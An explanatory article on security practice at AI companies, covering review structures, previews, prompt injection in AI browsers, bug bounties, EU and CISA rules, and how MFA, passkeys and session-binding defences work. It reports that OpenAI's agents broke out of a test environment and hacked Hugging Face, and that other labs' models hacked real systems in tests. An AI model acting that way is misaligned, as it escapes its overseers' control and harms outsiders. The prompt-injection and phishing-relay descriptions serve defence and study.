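A central security team can review proposals from every product group. Its members don't report to the manager whose launch they might delay, and they may notice when two groups' features are dangerous together, as ChatGPT's graphs and HTML previews were. But the team can easily become a bottleneck. If the product groups propose 30 changes a week and the reviewers can handle 10, the backlog will reach 260 changes in three months. The reviewers then have to decide what to skip, probably from short forms filled in by people who would prefer to avoid a review. In its red-team advertisement, Google calls this problem the "Agentic Launch Gap", the period when new AI abilities outpace traditional security reviews.

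Part of Google's approach is to put security engineers in the product groups, where they know the code and hear about ideas while they are still easy to change. DeepMind's red team also looks for design flaws long before the formal reviews begin. According to an earlier job advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team*, the team's members join high-priority launches as both advisers and attackers, while Google's central staff provide the basic protections.

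The drawback is that a security engineer who has spent a year with a product group will probably want its launches to succeed, and will see less of what other groups are building. There are also never enough of these engineers, so a feature that nobody considers a priority may get little attention. Google keeps its embedded product security engineers in one accountable team, which may reduce divided loyalties, though much depends on who decides their promotions.

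The company can also give developers secure, ready-made components, such as a standard way to check permissions. Anthropic has a Secure Frameworks team for this, which aims to eliminate whole classes of flaw without every developer having to become a security expert. In its *Engineering Manager, Cloud Security* job listing, Anthropic asks for self-service set-ups that prevent mistakes without slowing engineers down. Google wants its product security engineers to write secure libraries and templates.

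Shared components suit weekly releases best, because a developer who uses one gets the protection without waiting for a review. But they take time to build, and according to Anthropic's guide, the team can't build everything. Developers also bring in outside libraries such as MathLive, which may not follow the company's rules. When a shared component is faulty, the fault spreads to everything that relies on it, as happened with ChatGPT in March 2023. People still have to decide whether an assistant that reads mail from strangers should have web access.

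All three companies' advertisements describe some mixture of these arrangements, but none includes results showing which mixture works best. For a product that changes weekly, it seems sensible to use shared components for well-understood flaws and reserve the central reviewers for changes that add a new connection between trust zones. Embedded engineers can then tell the central team about those changes in time.

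### Limited previews

People who want to ship early argue that a limited preview reveals attacks and user habits that no test would have predicted. Their opponents reply that this makes the early users test subjects.

In August 2025, for example, Anthropic released its browser extension to 1,000 subscribers on its expensive Max plan. At the launch, the company published its own test results, which showed that planted instructions still succeeded 11.2% of the time with the extension's safeguards on. It opened the extension to all paying subscribers about four months later. An 11.2% failure rate would have been hard to defend in a product for millions of people, but it was easier to defend in a trial with 1,000 volunteers who could read the figure first.

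Previews reveal attacks less reliably than their supporters suggest. If an attack reaches one user in 10,000 each month, a preview with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of encountering it in a month, while a full release to 1 million people would produce about 100 victims. Criminals also have little reason to design attacks for a product that hardly anyone uses, so a preview with no attacks is weak evidence of safety. Previews do show what normal use looks like, which requests users approve without scrutiny, and how often the safeguards block legitimate work. The company needs this information to monitor the full release.

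Volunteers who join a preview can consent only for themselves, and their mailboxes are full of messages from people who never agreed to take part.

A company can also restrict what a feature does instead of how many people have it. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent when it blocked bank transfers by default. Such a limit protects both early and late users, and the company can relax it when it has better evidence.

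### Atlas and Astra

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025 while openly acknowledging the risk of prompt injection. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had tested the agent extensively with simulated attacks, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and added overlapping safeguards and new systems to detect attacks. He still called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He wanted people eventually to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison welcomed the admission but objected to the comparison, because a friend who abuses access to a browser faces social consequences and an AI system doesn't.

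LayerX reported its BioShocking attack on Atlas to OpenAI nine days after the launch. In *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, Pedhapati and sudi describe a separate flaw that let them control the browser's tabs, watch a user's activity live and capture the tokens people use to sign in to other sites. They say the flaw effectively broke the rule that stops one website from reading another, and that taking over accounts on Facebook, Reddit or GitHub would then have been trivial. Their attack exploited the browser's software, so OpenAI's warning about prompt injection would not have prepared anyone for it.

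*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, describes how the company meant to manage the risk it had accepted. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the product, rewarding it for success, and used that model for automated red-teaming. Stuckey told users to expect "rapid response loops", according to Fortune (2025). This approach is reasonable for a product whose main weakness can't be fully fixed, but it works only if OpenAI finds attacks first or quickly notices when someone else does, and users can't check whether it does either.

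The clearest documented delay involved a model, OpenAI's Astra, rather than a product feature. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool for storing software. They got onto the internet during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then held back Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems in tests before release. Thorough testing of an agent before launch can therefore harm outsiders if the test environment isn't properly closed.

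OpenAI delayed Astra after an incident. When a design review delays a feature, customers usually don't hear that an earlier launch was planned, so the public record probably understates the influence of ordinary reviews.

### Bug bounties

Companies also pay outsiders to find flaws their own reviews missed. In a bug bounty, the company states which products researchers may test and under what rules. Its staff try to reproduce each reported flaw, rate its severity, have it fixed and pay the finder. Anthropic's engineers also look for the root cause, which should show whether the same mistake exists elsewhere.

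OpenAI started its bug bounty programme in April 2023 with a maximum reward of $20,000, and later raised the maximum to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what researchers usually receive. Fortune (2023) found that payments in the programme's first days averaged $1,287.50 and that most were between $200 and $300. In October 2026, Parameter Labs received $5,000 for the HTML preview flaw, an amount Willison thought too low. Another report to OpenAI earned $2,000 with the same P1 rating, the highest on the scale used by the bounty platform Bugcrowd (Uzonyi, 2026, *URGENT*).

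The criticism looks fair given what OpenAI pays its own staff. It advertises a salary of $347,000 to $490,000 for the engineer who attacks its agent products, so $5,000 buys about three or four days of that person's time. Parameter's researchers had to get past several protections, and they would have earned nothing if they had failed at the last one. But a good find also brings security firms publicity and sometimes business. Hacktron, which received $6,500 for taking over OpenAI employees' accounts, now advertises a partnership with OpenAI to look for more flaws. Higher rewards can also attract many poor reports that staff have to read. AI has already increased the number of real ones. Fabian (2026), the head of Google's red teams, writes in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that bounty programmes are receiving many more vulnerabilities.

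OpenAI raised its rewards within days of Willison's comment, though it had presumably planned the change before then. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, gives the new limits:

| Finding | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex | $30,000 before bonuses |
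| Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000 before bonuses |
| Exceptional critical flaw with all bonuses | $172,000 |

Researchers can earn the bonuses through good reports and a record of earlier finds. OpenAI will also run short campaigns with separate bonus money for newly launched features, which should attract skilled attackers to a new product before criminals target it. The company promised to make up any difference on rewards paid in the 30 days before the announcement. Parameter found its flaw in October and was paid by the end of the month, so it almost certainly qualifies, but it isn't publicly known whether it received more.

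OpenAI covers prompt injection under a separate program, the Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened in March 2026. The program includes agents and connectors and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. At those rates, a researcher who used planted text to steal a user's email would earn much less than one who stole the same email through a critical flaw in ordinary code.

OpenAI's rules require an attack to work at least half the time to qualify for a reward. The threshold spares staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, a real difficulty with language models. But it excludes attacks that would still be worthwhile to a criminal. If a hostile email works one time in ten, a campaign against 20,000 users of the inbox assistant would compromise 2,000 of them, yet the researcher who discovered it would not qualify for a reward. It might be better for OpenAI to have researchers measure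 the success rate over a fixed number of attempts, and to base the payment on that rate.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the CISA pledge

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include devices and software. A hosted service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product could not perform one of its functions without the service. Standalone online services are generally outside the Act, although other EU security law may apply to them.

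As a result, the Act may treat the same servers differently depending on how people use them. ChatGPT's desktop app is software that OpenAI supplies to customers, so the Act probably covers both the app and the servers that answer its requests. Someone who uses ChatGPT through an ordinary browser may be using those servers as a stand-alone service, which the Act probably doesn't cover. OpenAI's Atlas browser is clearly a product, and the Act puts browsers in a class of "important" products with stricter rules for proving that they comply.

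The reporting duty took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. "Actively exploited" means that a malicious attacker has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. The duty therefore doesn't cover a flaw that only honest researchers have demonstrated, which appears to be the case with Parameter's.

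Most of the other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to document a risk assessment, provide security updates, have a policy for handling reports of flaws, and release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It's unclear how regulators will apply the rule on known vulnerabilities to an AI browser whose maker says that prompt injection is unsolved. They could treat prompt injection as a general hazard to reduce in line with the risk assessment, and count only specific working attacks as vulnerabilities. If they counted prompt injection itself as a known vulnerability, a signed risk acceptance could become evidence against the company that wrote it.

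The American equivalent, the Secure by Design pledge, is voluntary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched it in May 2024 for makers of business software, including cloud services, so it covers the AI products that signatories host for companies. Google was among the first to sign. Signatories pledge to make measurable progress on seven goals within a year, but face no penalty if they don't.

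The first goal on CISA's list is to get more customers to use multi-factor authentication. Another is to publish flaws promptly under CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue. Companies have often not assigned these numbers to flaws in hosted services, because customers have nothing to install when the company fixes its own servers. OpenAI's own policy is to reserve a number for a confirmed flaw, list it on a public page and credit the finder on request. Customers can then see what kinds of mistake a company keeps making, at least among the flaws it decides to number.

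## How does multi-factor authentication work, and how much does each kind stop?

The forms of multi-factor authentication (MFA) that the CISA pledge promotes differ considerably in which attacks they stop. A six-digit code and a passkey both stop an attacker who has only a stolen password, but only the passkey also stops one who runs a fake sign-in page and immediately uses whatever the victim types.

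### Three kinds of proof

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two of three kinds of proof, or factors: something the user knows, such as a password; something the user has, such as a phone; and something the user is, such as a fingerprint. Two passwords don't count as MFA because they are the same kind of proof, and an attack that steals one will usually steal the other. A fake sign-in page can collect both, and infostealer malware can copy both from the browser. Requiring a phone as well helps because a criminal who buys a stolen password on Telegram doesn't get the phone with it.

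The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the sign-in rules for federal agencies, and many companies adopt them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) accept a fingerprint or face only together with a physical device. A face is not a secret, and nobody can replace it after a leak. NIST also allows a false match rate of up to 1 in 10,000, which is reasonable for someone holding the right phone but too high for a website where anyone in the world can try to sign in.

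One action can supply two factors. When a user unlocks a key stored in her phone with a fingerprint, she shows that she has the phone and that she is its owner, and the service does not need to receive the fingerprint.

OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)* lists four methods for its accounts: text messages, authenticator apps, push prompts and passkeys. Most other services choose from the same four.

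### Text messages

After the user enters her password, the service generates a random code, stores it with her account and sends it to her registered phone number. She types the code into the sign-in page, and the service checks it against the stored one. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limit each code to one use within ten minutes.

A texted code proves that the user can receive messages sent to a certain number, not that she has the phone. A criminal who persuades the phone company to move the number to another SIM card will receive the codes instead. NIST therefore tells services to look for signs of this, such as a recent SIM change, before they send a code. It also classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", the only method with that status. A service that uses them has to offer an alternative, explain the risk to users, and plan for when NIST no longer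 allows them.

### Authenticator codes

An authenticator app needs no message. During set-up the service creates a secret key and usually displays it as a QR code, which the user scans. The app and the service then both hold the key, and each can calculate the current code from the key and the time. The standard method comes from M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*. In simplified form:

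T = (current time − starting time) ÷ 30 seconds, rounded down

Code = the last six digits of Truncate(HMAC(K, T))

K is the secret key and T is the number of 30-second steps since the starting time, normally the beginning of 1970. HMAC is a function that mixes the two into a long output, which looks random to anyone without the key. Truncate picks out part of that output and turns it into a number. T is 1 at 59 seconds after the starting time and becomes 2 a second later, when the app shows an unrelated code.

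The service does the same calculation and checks whether its answer matches what the user typed, so it has to keep every user's key in usable form. A thief who copied the database of authenticator keys could generate everyone's codes. NIST therefore requires services to allow only the software that needs the keys to access them. Passwords are easier to protect because a service needs to store only a hash, a one-way scrambling that lets it check a password without keeping it.

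Clocks drift and people type slowly, so services often accept slightly old codes. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing no more than one extra step for network delay. They also describe a service that tolerates clock drift by checking the current step and the two before it, so it would accept a code up to 89 seconds old.

### The odds of guessing a code

There are a million possible six-digit codes. If a service accepts the codes for three time steps, each guess has 3 chances in a million of being right, and five guesses have about 15 in a million. An attacker who had the correct passwords for a million accounts and made five guesses on each would get into about 15.

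These odds depend on the service limiting the number of guesses. With no limit, a program that made ten guesses a second would have an even chance of guessing a valid code in less than six and a half hours. Changing the code wouldn't prevent this, since every guess has the same chance of being right.

NIST requires a service to disable the method after at most 100 failed attempts in a row. At that limit, an attacker's chance of guessing correctly is about 1 in 3,300. Many services will want a lower limit, but a very low one makes it easy for a stranger to lock the owner out by failing on purpose. For text messages, NIST also requires that sending a new code not reset the count of failures. Otherwise an attacker could keep guessing indefinitely by requesting a new code every few attempts.

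### Push prompts

With a push prompt, the service sends a request to an app that the user registered earlier, and the user approves or rejects it on their phone. The app holds a key that identifies it, which lets the service check that the answer came from that app. Unlike a six-digit code, the prompt can also show the location and type of device used to sign in.

If a login prompt needs only a tap, an attacker with the password can trigger one prompt after another until the owner taps "Yes" to make them stop. NIST calls this an "authentication fatigue" attack. It no longer accepts prompts where the user only compares two numbers and approves, because people approve without comparing them.

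The user now has to copy information from one screen to the other, for example by typing a number from the sign-in page into the phone. Someone receiving repeated prompts from an attacker can't do this by accident, because the number is on the attacker's screen. NIST doesn't accept choosing the number from a short list. A user who taps one of three numbers without looking will be right a third of the time.

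### Relaying a code through a fake site

An attacker doesn't have to guess a code if he can persuade the user to hand it over. Suppose the office manager follows a link to a convincing copy of her sign-in page and enters her password. The attacker enters the same password on the real site, which sends her a code. She types the code into the fake page, and a few seconds later the attacker enters it on the real site and is signed in as her.

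The code was genuine, current and unused, so it passed every check. Shortening its life from 89 seconds to 30 would barely hinder the operator. NIST says that no method relying on manual entry counts as phishing-resistant, because a code that a person types isn't tied to the particular connection she is using. Number matching fails in the same way. The fake page shows her the number from the operator's screen, and she types it into her phone, approving his sign-in.

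In the autumn of 2026, criminals used AI products as bait for this kind of attack. The Hacker News' *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (2026) describes research by Oleg Zaytsev and Ofek Ronen of Island, a company that makes a browser for businesses. The criminals built websites under the names of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity, Manus and Meta's Muse, offering advertising tools that didn't exist. Each site had its own sales pitch, and the ChatGPT one promised a briefing on the customer's Google adverts every Monday. The Muse site appeared on 16 September, little more than a week after Meta launched the real Muse.

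Every site had a "Connect" button for linking an advertising account. Clicking it displayed a fake browser window, drawn inside the page, with a Google or Okta sign-in page and the correct address at the top. The real browser was still on the criminals' site, but a careful visitor could easily have checked the address in the fake window instead of the real one.

As the victim typed, a person behind the page tried the password on the real service and chose what the victim would see next, such as a request for a texted code or an authenticator code, a prompt to approve on the phone, or a number to match. The operator could also reject a code and ask for another, or keep the victim waiting. The platform could therefore adapt to almost any MFA the account used, although the challenges Zaytsev listed to The Hacker News did not include a passkey.

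The criminals targeted accounts at Google, Meta, TikTok and Okta, not at the AI companies. Stolen Google or Okta accounts could still let them into AI services, because many people sign in to those services with Google and many employers use Okta for single sign-on.

Other campaigns have used the same brands. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes emails that appeared to come from ChatGPT and threatened to move the recipient to the free plan unless they updated their payment method within seven days. A button in the emails led through several redirects, some on legitimate sites, to a phishing kit. In November, TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* reported on attacks that used reverse proxies, servers that pass traffic between the victim and the real site, to target Microsoft and Google accounts. A proxy can do this automatically, so the criminals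 don't need a person watching each victim.

### How a passkey sign-in works

A passkey consists of two mathematically related keys. The private key stays with the user and can sign data. The service holds the public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. When the office manager sets up a passkey, her device creates the pair for that one website and sends over only the public key. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the technical standard for passkeys, sets out what happens when she returns. The main steps are:

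1. The service generates a random number, called a challenge, and sends it to her browser.
2. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the website she is actually visiting.
3. Her device asks for a fingerprint, face or PIN, and checks it without sending it anywhere.
4. The device uses the private key to sign data that covers both the challenge and the website's address.
5. The service checks the signature with her public key, and confirms that the challenge is the one it just issued and that the address is its own.

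The challenge prevents anyone from recording a sign-in and reusing it, because each sign-in uses a different number. NIST requires the challenge to be at least 64 bits long, which allows about 18 billion billion possibilities, and W3C's sample code uses 256 bits. The signature proves that the private key was present. Microsoft's published server code (*DefaultPasskeyHandler.cs*) makes the same comparison of challenge and address when a user first registers a passkey.

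The relay fails at the second step. The operator can get a genuine challenge from Google and pass it to the office manager's browser. But her browser is connected to the fake site, so it looks for a passkey for that site and finds none. The drawing of an address bar makes no difference, because the browser uses its own record of which site it is connected to. Even if her device did sign something, the signed data would contain the fake address and Google would reject it. The operator can't change the address without invalidating the signature.

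NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person signing in. Codes and prompts rely on the user to notice the fraud, but a passkey protects her even if she believes a fake page is real, because she has nothing to give it.

| Method | Kept on the user's side | Kept by the service | Sent at sign-in | What the service checks |
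|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text message | A phone that receives messages for the number | The number and the current code | The code | That the code matches, is recent and is unused |
| Authenticator app | A secret key | The same secret key | A code calculated from the key and the time | That its own calculation gives the same code |
| Push prompt | A key that identifies the app | The means to verify that key | An approval, ideally with a number from the sign-in page | That the registered app approved this sign-in |
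| Passkey | A private key | The public key | A signature covering the challenge and the address | The signature, the challenge and the address |

A thief who copies the service's passkey database also gains very little, because public keys can't sign anything.

The protection depends on the website's address being trustworthy. If an attacker fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real address, a passkey might not hold up, though this attack is much harder than building a fake page. NIST recognises a stricter design, channel binding, which would withstand it because the signature covers the encrypted connection itself. The latest version of the WebAuthn standard, from August 2026, lets one passkey work on several of a company's websites, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. This is convenient for a company with a different address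 in each country, but the company has to keep every listed address secure because the passkey will work on all of them.

A fake site can also get around a passkey by asking for a password and a texted code, if the account still accepts them. So adding a passkey doesn't make an account more resistant to phishing while a weaker sign-in method still works.

### Synced and hardware-bound passkeys

A user's devices share a synced passkey through a cloud service such as Apple's iCloud Keychain. If she loses her phone, she can sign in to iCloud on a new one and keep using the passkey. A hardware-bound passkey stays on a single device, such as a security key, which is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Software can't copy the passkey off the device, so anyone who wants to use it needs the device itself. Losing the device means losing the passkey, so the owner should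 register a second passkey on another device.

Both kinds check the website's address, so a fake site can't relay either, but NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* lists several other risks of syncing. An attacker who takes over the cloud account, perhaps by abusing its recovery process, may get every passkey in it. Some systems also let people send a passkey to someone else, who can then misuse it. The user's provider can reduce the first risk by encrypting the passkeys with a secret it doesn't hold and requiring MFA before a new device joins the account.

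NIST doesn't think these risks justify refusing synced passkeys from the public, and points out that people share passwords and codes too. It also warns agencies against requiring proof of which manufacturer's device holds the passkey, because few consumer products can supply it and users who were turned away would probably go back to text message codes. NIST's position seems right for most people, but someone a government might want to spy on has a better reason to put up with a hardware key.

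NIST's three assurance levels reflect the difference:

| Level | What the user must prove | Phishing resistance | Synced passkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One factor | Not required | Accepted |
| 2 | Two different factors | The service must offer it as an option | Accepted |
| 3 | Two different factors, including a key that cannot leave its hardware | Required | Not accepted |

A password with a texted code still meets level 2, so a service can comply while many of its users remain vulnerable to relay attacks. Federal staff must use a phishing-resistant method. Agencies must also use at least level 2 wherever they make personal information available online, so an agency that offered the public a chat assistant with a saved history would presumably need at least level 2.

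A passkey doesn't always count as two factors. Some security keys need only a touch, which shows that somebody has the key but not who. The passkey's reply to the service includes a marker that records whether the device checked a fingerprint, face or PIN. If the device checked none of these, NIST treats the passkey as a single factor and the service has to ask for another.

### Google's study of login challenges

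*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed figures by method. When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof, which the researchers call a challenge. They collected more than 350,000 challenges that Google gave hijackers between February and May 2018, and counted how many the hijackers passed.

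The researchers identified the hijackers in three ways. For automated programs, or bots, they sampled 300,000 sign-ins that Google's bot detection had flagged. For phishing, they started from 400,000 accounts whose passwords criminals had recently stolen and looked for groups of sign-ins that shared the same tools, which gave them 50,867 challenges. They checked 100 of the suspected phishing sign-ins by hand, and all were real hijacking attempts. For targeted attacks, they had 453 challenges from 214 accounts.

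The table gives the share of challenges that the hijackers did not pass, with the margin of error in percentage points.

| Challenge | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Both of 2 attacks stopped |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Texted code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Authenticator code | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few to report |
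| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% ± 1 | 92% ± 3 | Too few to report |
| Security question | Not used against bots | 93% ± 4 | Too few to report |
| Recalling the phone number on file | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
| Recalling the last sign-in location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | Too few to report |

Any challenge that involved a device stopped the bots, which had only lists of stolen passwords. Phishers did far better when a challenge asked for a fact that the victim could type into a fake page, which supports the point about two passwords. Security questions also ask for facts but worked better, probably because victims had forgotten the answers. Phishers who tried to answer one were wrong 78% of the time, compared with 22% for real users.

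Prompts stopped a larger share of both phishing and targeted attacks than texted codes did, and both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. Doerfler and colleagues think the extra information in prompts helped, since a prompt that mentions a sign-in from another country gives the victim a reason to refuse. Authenticator codes were not detectably better than texted codes against phishing in a sample this size, and a fake site can relay either kind.

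The perfect score for security keys is weak evidence on its own, because its margin of error implies only about a dozen phishing attempts. The check on the website's address is a stronger reason to expect keys to stop phishing, and the figures are consistent with it.

Hijackers who skipped a challenge or gave up also count as stopped. Phishers skipped 38% of the texted codes and 45% of the prompts, and some of them may have got in another way. Measured by account, including accounts where Google never issued a challenge, Google's defences stopped 92% of the phishing attacks.

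The main difficulty with using these rates now is that they depend on how many phishers were relaying codes in 2018, and criminals now have kits that do the relaying for them. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a live relay beats a texted code 80% of the time and that a phisher without one never does. Texted codes would then stop 96% of attacks if 5% of phishers used a relay, but only 60% if half of them did. The 96% in Google's table could have come from a mixture of this kind.

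Challenges also stop legitimate users. Google (2019) reports that 38% of users in one experiment didn't have their phone with them when challenged. Google says it doesn't challenge every sign-in because of this friction and the risk of lockouts. People who had turned on two-factor sign-in passed 82% of texted codes at the first attempt, compared with 45% for people whom Google challenged without warning on a familiar device. The second group could skip the challenge after five seconds, so its pass rate would be higher in practice. Over 97% of users got into their accounts within a short time.

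### Microsoft's study of business accounts

Google's figures cover what happens after a hijacker reaches a challenge. Microsoft's 2023 paper *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues) estimated how much MFA lowers the risk for accounts in general. Between April and September 2022, the researchers studied accounts that employers and other organisations manage through Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's sign-in system.

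Microsoft couldn't inspect every account, so specialists reviewed a sample of those with suspicious activity and counted the compromised ones. The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate what share of all compromised accounts they had counted, and scaled up the count accordingly. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many people inject drugs, because few people admit to it in surveys.

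| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts that reviewers found | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of the real total | 2.20–3.01% | 0.18–0.26% |
| Estimated real total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The risk reduction is 99.22%, calculated as 1 − (0.0079 / 1.0071). This is more informative than the paper's other headline figure, that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, because about 99% of accounts without MFA also stayed secure.

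The 99.22% figure depends heavily on the scaling. The totals and percentages imply that the two groups were similar in size, at a little over 700 million accounts each. Reviewers found ten times as many compromised accounts in the group without MFA, and scaling raised that to an estimated 119 times as many. If reviewers had caught the same share of compromised accounts in both groups, the risk reduction would have been about 91%. That is still a large benefit, but it leaves roughly 12 times as much risk as the published figure does.

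The study did not assign MFA to accounts at random. An organisation that requires MFA probably also trains its staff, updates its software and notices odd behaviour sooner, and those habits may explain some of the difference between the groups. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the sign-in system, though few other organisations could have examined so many accounts.

A second part of the study does not use the scaling. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords and looked back over the 30 days before anyone discovered the leak. In 7,861 cases, the account had MFA and an attacker had definitely tried the password. MFA stopped the attacker in 98.56% of these cases and failed in about 113. This percentage is the share of attacks that failed, with no comparison group, though the paper calls it a risk reduction too.

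| Method | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval in Microsoft's Authenticator app | 0.97% |
| Code from the Authenticator app | 0.99% |
| Texted code | 1.66% |

Text messages stopped 98.3% of attacks, and the app stopped 99.0%. The paper describes text messages as 40.8% less effective because it compares failure rates, and the app's was about 41% lower. The rates also imply that only about 25 of the 113 successful attacks were against accounts using the app, so the exact size of its advantage is uncertain. The breakdown has no figures for passkeys or security keys.

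## What does multi-factor authentication leave open?

The hijackers Google challenged and those who tried leaked passwords in Microsoft's study had to get past a sign-in page. An attacker who copies a session token or an API key bypasses that page. MFA may also do nothing against someone who persuades the service to hand over the account, or who plants instructions for an assistant that is already signed in.

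### Why a stolen session token works

Web servers handle each request separately, so after sign-in the browser has to send the session token with every request to identify the user. The web security specialist Scott Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* that even the strongest sign-in therefore ends in a short string of characters that anyone who holds it can use to impersonate the user.

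If malware copies the office manager's token after she signs in with a security key, a criminal can load it into his own browser. The service finds the token in its records and shows him her conversations. It doesn't require the security key, because nobody is signing in. Kirk describes criminals doing this with "anti-detect" browsers and networks of proxies, which help them look like ordinary customers.

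A stolen token can still do harm after it expires or the session ends, because the thief can still read any personal details it contains. In the stolen data that Okta examined, nearly 18% of the tokens in one common format contained readable personal details, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses.

### Shorter sessions, alerts and session lists

The simplest defence is to end sessions sooner. If sessions last 30 days and one is stolen at a random moment, the thief has 15 days left on average. With one-day sessions he has 12 hours, still enough to copy a chat history. The user also has to sign in 30 times as often, which annoys her and makes her easier to phish, because she gets used to typing her password and code whenever a login page appears.

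An alert about new sign-ins will miss a replayed token, because replaying one involves no new sign-in. The service has to watch for changes during a session, such as a sudden move to another country. Kirk recommends this monitoring, which Okta sells, and a single command that ends all of a user's sessions. Helme considers signals such as location and browser type noisy and easy to fake. A rule that ends the session after every change will sign out travellers and VPN users, but a looser rule will miss a thief whose proxy is in the victim's town.

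In June 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a list of their active sessions. Each entry can show the device or browser, approximate location, sign-in time and OpenAI app in use (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*). Users can end one session or all of them, though ending all of them can take up to 30 minutes.

The list helps only if she looks at it. Even then, a copied token may not appear as a separate entry, because the service may count the thief's activity and the owner's as one session. The list is also unavailable on accounts that use single sign-on, and it leaves out third-party apps and the command-line version of Codex. The Codex omission matters because newer infostealers specifically target Codex sign-in data.

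### Tying a session to a device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a system that Google designed with Microsoft, makes a copied cookie useless on another machine after a few minutes. It works in three steps:

1. After the user signs in, her browser creates a pair of keys for that session. The private key stays in a security chip in her computer, and the service receives the public key.
2. The service issues an extra cookie that lasts only a few minutes. In Helme's example it lasts five.
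3. Before the cookie expires, the browser signs a new challenge with the private key. The service checks the signature and issues the next cookie.

A thief who copies every cookie has at most five minutes before he needs a signature he can't produce. Each session has its own keys, so websites can't use the keys to track a computer from one session to the next.

In April, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the public release of DBSC for Chrome on Windows. It reports a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but gives no figure. By the end of May, DBSC was available to personal accounts and on by default for Google's business customers, whose administrators can't turn it off (Google, *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). It began to reach Chrome on Macs in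 August (Belfiore, *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*, 2026).

Some of the unexpired Google tokens that Okta counted may have been useless to a thief because they belonged to sessions that work only on the victim's own computer.

The best public figure for coverage comes from Helme's company, Report URI, which monitors security problems on websites. It has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September. Three weeks later, 67.7% of active sessions were using it, as Helme (2026) reports in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*. The rest still had ordinary cookies, mostly because their browsers didn't support DBSC. Report URI's customers are mainly developers and security professionals, so a consumer service might get a different result. Helme believes Report URI was one of the first to use DBSC in production outside Google,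 which suggests that few AI companies other than Google had adopted it by then.

DBSC requires nothing of users unless developers make a mistake. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes several. In one case, the browser sent a normal request with the old cookie 205 milliseconds into a renewal that took 1,235 milliseconds. The server treated the cookie as stolen and signed the user out. A worse mistake left no visible sign. The page that loaded just after login overwrote the record of the session's key, so the server treated the browser as one that didn't support DBSC and accepted the ordinary cookie alone.

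W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), the draft standard, describes the system's limits. Malware that is still on the computer can use the session there and can probably have the chip sign challenges. If the malware controls the browser when the user signs in, it can attach the session to a key of its own. A phisher who relays a sign-in doesn't need to do that, because the new session starts on his own computer.

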